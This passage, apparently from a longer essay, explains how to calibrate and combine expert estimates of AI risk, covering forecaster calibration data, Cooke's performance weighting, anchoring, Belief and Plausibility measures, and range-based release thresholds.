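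Even these forecasters did not widen their ranges enough when they knew less. Their 50% ranges were only slightly wider for 24-hour forecasts (6.4°F) than for 12-hour forecasts (6.1°F). The 24-hour ranges contained the actual temperature 39.4% of the time, which implies about 52% for the 12-hour ranges. With only 66 forecasts of each kind, chance could explain part of the difference.

The wording of the question mattered too. Two other forecasters at the same office estimated the probability that the temperature would fall within a fixed-width range around their best guess. They gave 60% on average for ranges that contained the temperature 46% of the time, and 80% for ranges that contained it 66% of the time. Long experience with temperatures had not made them well calibrated on an unfamiliar kind of question, although differences between the individual forecasters could also explain the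 result.

Weather forecasters are less well calibrated in everyday use than their reputation suggests. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million US rain forecasts, including 1.4 million from the National Weather Service. In the warmer half of the year, the service's three-day forecasts gave an average 15.8% chance of rain, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the service usually did not display a 10% chance, and the researchers counted a missing figure as zero.

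Bickel and colleagues also found that most of the service's probabilities failed a strict calibration test, but the sample was so large that the test could detect very small errors. Over 10,000 forecasts of a 30% chance of rain, for example, the service would have failed if it rained less than 28.8% or more than 31.2% of the time.

AI risk assessors get far less feedback than weather forecasters. If an expert's 80% ranges contain the truth only 68% of the time, an evaluator needs about 77 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence at the 5% significance level. A weather forecaster who gives two ranges per shift gets that many in about two months, while an assessor who makes six checkable estimates a year would need about 13 years.

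### Weighting experts by their scores

An organisation that can't train its experts can still give more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers. The best-known method, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and scores them for accuracy and informativeness on test questions from their own field (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019).

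For each quantity, an expert typically gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. To measure how far the results differ from this, analysts calculate

2N × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)]

where N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, p is the share that should have, and the sum is over the four intervals. The accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Analysts find it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The informativeness score is higher when an expert concentrates probability on fewer values. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

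In this example, two experts answer ten test questions, and Expert B gives much narrower ranges:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Distance from perfect calibration | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness score (assumed) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

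Expert B's ranges are more informative, but only four in ten contain the truth. Suppose A now gives a 30% chance that a new model will exceed some danger threshold and B gives 2%. The ordinary average is 16%, but the weighted average is 29.9%. Analysts often exclude anyone whose accuracy score is below 0.05, which would give B's estimate no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and overall the weighted combination of their judgments was more accurate and informative than an equal-weight one. Weighting did better on the test questions in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison is biased towards weighting because the same answers determined the weights. A fairer check uses some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest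 to score the result. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, in *Resources*, reports such checks for 62 studies and concludes that weighting is worthwhile.

These checks still don't show how well the method does on the questions experts were hired to answer, because the true values seldom become known. Critics also point out that weighting takes considerable effort and isn't guaranteed to beat a simple average. Luck can also have a large influence on the weights, because a perfectly calibrated expert's accuracy score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Even if two experts are perfectly calibrated and equally informative, there is about a one in four chance that one of them gets at least four times the other's weight.

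Good test questions for AI risk would concern the same kind of quantity as the real estimates and have answers that will be known within months. Experts could predict how often testers will bypass a new model's safeguards, how many novices will complete a laboratory task with its help, or how much ransomware victims will pay next quarter. The questions should also cover several models and harms, so that their outcomes are largely independent.

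Even for cyberattacks, reliable answers may be hard to get. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage past attacks caused. They also expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce, which would leave no baseline for measuring uplift. The method could still reasonably be used to weight estimates of ransom payments, but the results of the 2022 tournament give no reason to use it for extinction risk.

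### Keeping anchors out

Roy-Stang and Davies write that knowing about anchoring does not protect people from it, but they describe a training exercise that did reduce it, in which people wrote several reasons why the anchor had nothing to do with the quantity they were estimating. An assessor could list reasons why the last model's score might be a poor guide to the new one's, though dismissing that score completely would be a mistake. Roy-Stang and Davies also recommend paying people for accuracy, but payment made little or no difference in the anchoring metastudy.

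If experts write down their estimates before they talk, nobody can anchor on the first speaker. Suppose five equally skilled experts make independent errors. The average of their private estimates has a typical error 45% as large as one expert's. If four of them hear the fifth's figure first and move 40% of the way towards it, the typical error of the average rises to 57% of one expert's, about what three independent experts would achieve. The IDEA protocol includes a private round, which works even when there are no known outcomes to check the estimates against.

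An organiser can collect a first estimate from each expert, then show them the earlier figure and let them revise. Hiding earlier figures altogether would deprive experts of useful evidence. Comparing the two estimates shows how far each person moved, but not how much of that movement was justified.

Showing several reference figures instead of one may also help, since even an unmatched list of African populations protected students from anchors. But a badly chosen list can mislead, as the ten examples in the public survey on extinction may have done. An organiser could give each half of a panel a different list and treat any large difference between the two halves' answers as a warning.

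### Uncertainty without a single probability

A probability of 15% can mean that someone has good evidence against an event or that they know almost nothing about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes two measures to distinguish these cases. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

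Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one showing a star and two blank. The Belief that a roll will produce a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might also have stars. Someone who goes by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, represents ignorance about the hidden sides.

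Suppose two independent experts put their confidence in an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent evidence against a catastrophe, each expert's Plausibility equals their Belief. If the remainder is ignorance, both consider a catastrophe fully plausible. The difference also affects what happens when an analyst combines their views:

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
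|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the top row, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. In the other rows, the experts agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict between them. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest to 100%, so Belief becomes 3 ÷ 71, or 4.2%.

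A decision-maker who sees both measures can tell whether to look for more evidence or act on what is already known, and may also understand disagreements better. Lohn shows that the concerned and sceptical groups whose extinction estimates differed 250-fold could in principle have the same Belief in extinction and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. To find out whether this is the case, policymakers would also need to ask experts how strong the evidence for extinction is and how strong the evidence against it is.

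In exchange, the decision-maker no longer has a number to multiply by the size of a loss and compare with other risks. They also have to choose a combining rule, and in this example Belief ranges from 3% to 32% depending on the rule and on what the experts meant. Plausibility doesn't help much in ranking dangers if it is close to 100% for every danger that nobody has evidence against.

Lohn acknowledges that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and might do so less accurately than with probabilities, which they have more practice using. The main benefit Lohn claims is clearer communication. An overconfident expert could still understate their ignorance, and an anchor could still influence the numbers.

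### Outside review and the upper end

Outside reviewers caught understatements in the Reactor Safety Study and in Anthropic's August report, but no controlled comparison has measured how much review improves calibration. Reviewers would be less exposed to anchoring if they wrote down their own conclusion from the evidence before seeing the company's.

They could also build a separate risk model. Jackson and colleagues favour using several models over one, because agreement between models with different assumptions is reassuring and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. But if every model starts from the same estimate of 700 criminal affiliates, their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right.

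A company can also make its decisions less sensitive to overprecision by acting on the upper end of a range instead of the best estimate. Suppose it holds back any model that could plausibly cause more than $100 million of damage a year. Its experts' best estimate is $60 million, and the upper end of their 80% range is $95 million, so the model passes. But if their past ranges were typically 78% as wide as they should have been, the company should divide the $35 million gap between the two figures by 0.78. This raises the upper end to about $105 million, so the model fails.

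This rule works for an unprecedented harm only if the upper end of the range is high enough. Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their results may be closer to lower bounds. Staff who want to release a model could also report a narrow range to help their case, which is a reason to have someone else set the range.

### Ranges that are too wide

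Correcting for overconfidence can go too far. Widening the 80% ranges in AI Digest's survey by dividing their widths by 0.78 would have raised their hit rate from 77.5% to about 88%. Economists' forecasts for the next few months were already slightly too cautious, so widening them would have made them worse. The size of the correction should be based on results from the same kind of question, not on overconfidence research in general.

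Once outcomes are known, an organisation can penalise experts both for giving wide ranges and for missing the true value. A standard penalty for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. If the true value is 30, the penalty is 20 for a range of 20 to 40 and 100 for a range of 0 to 100. A range of 24 to 26 misses by 4, so its penalty is 2 + 20 × 4, or 82. Experts who know they will be scored this way gain nothing by making their ranges uselessly wide.

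Nobody can calculate this penalty for the probability of a catastrophe that never happens. An organisation has to base its correction on questions it can check, without knowing whether that correction is too small or too large. If the corrected range extends above the threshold for every new model, a rule based on the upper end would block them all, including harmless ones. The organisation can still narrow a range honestly by collecting more evidence, for example by running a larger trial of how much the model helps novices.
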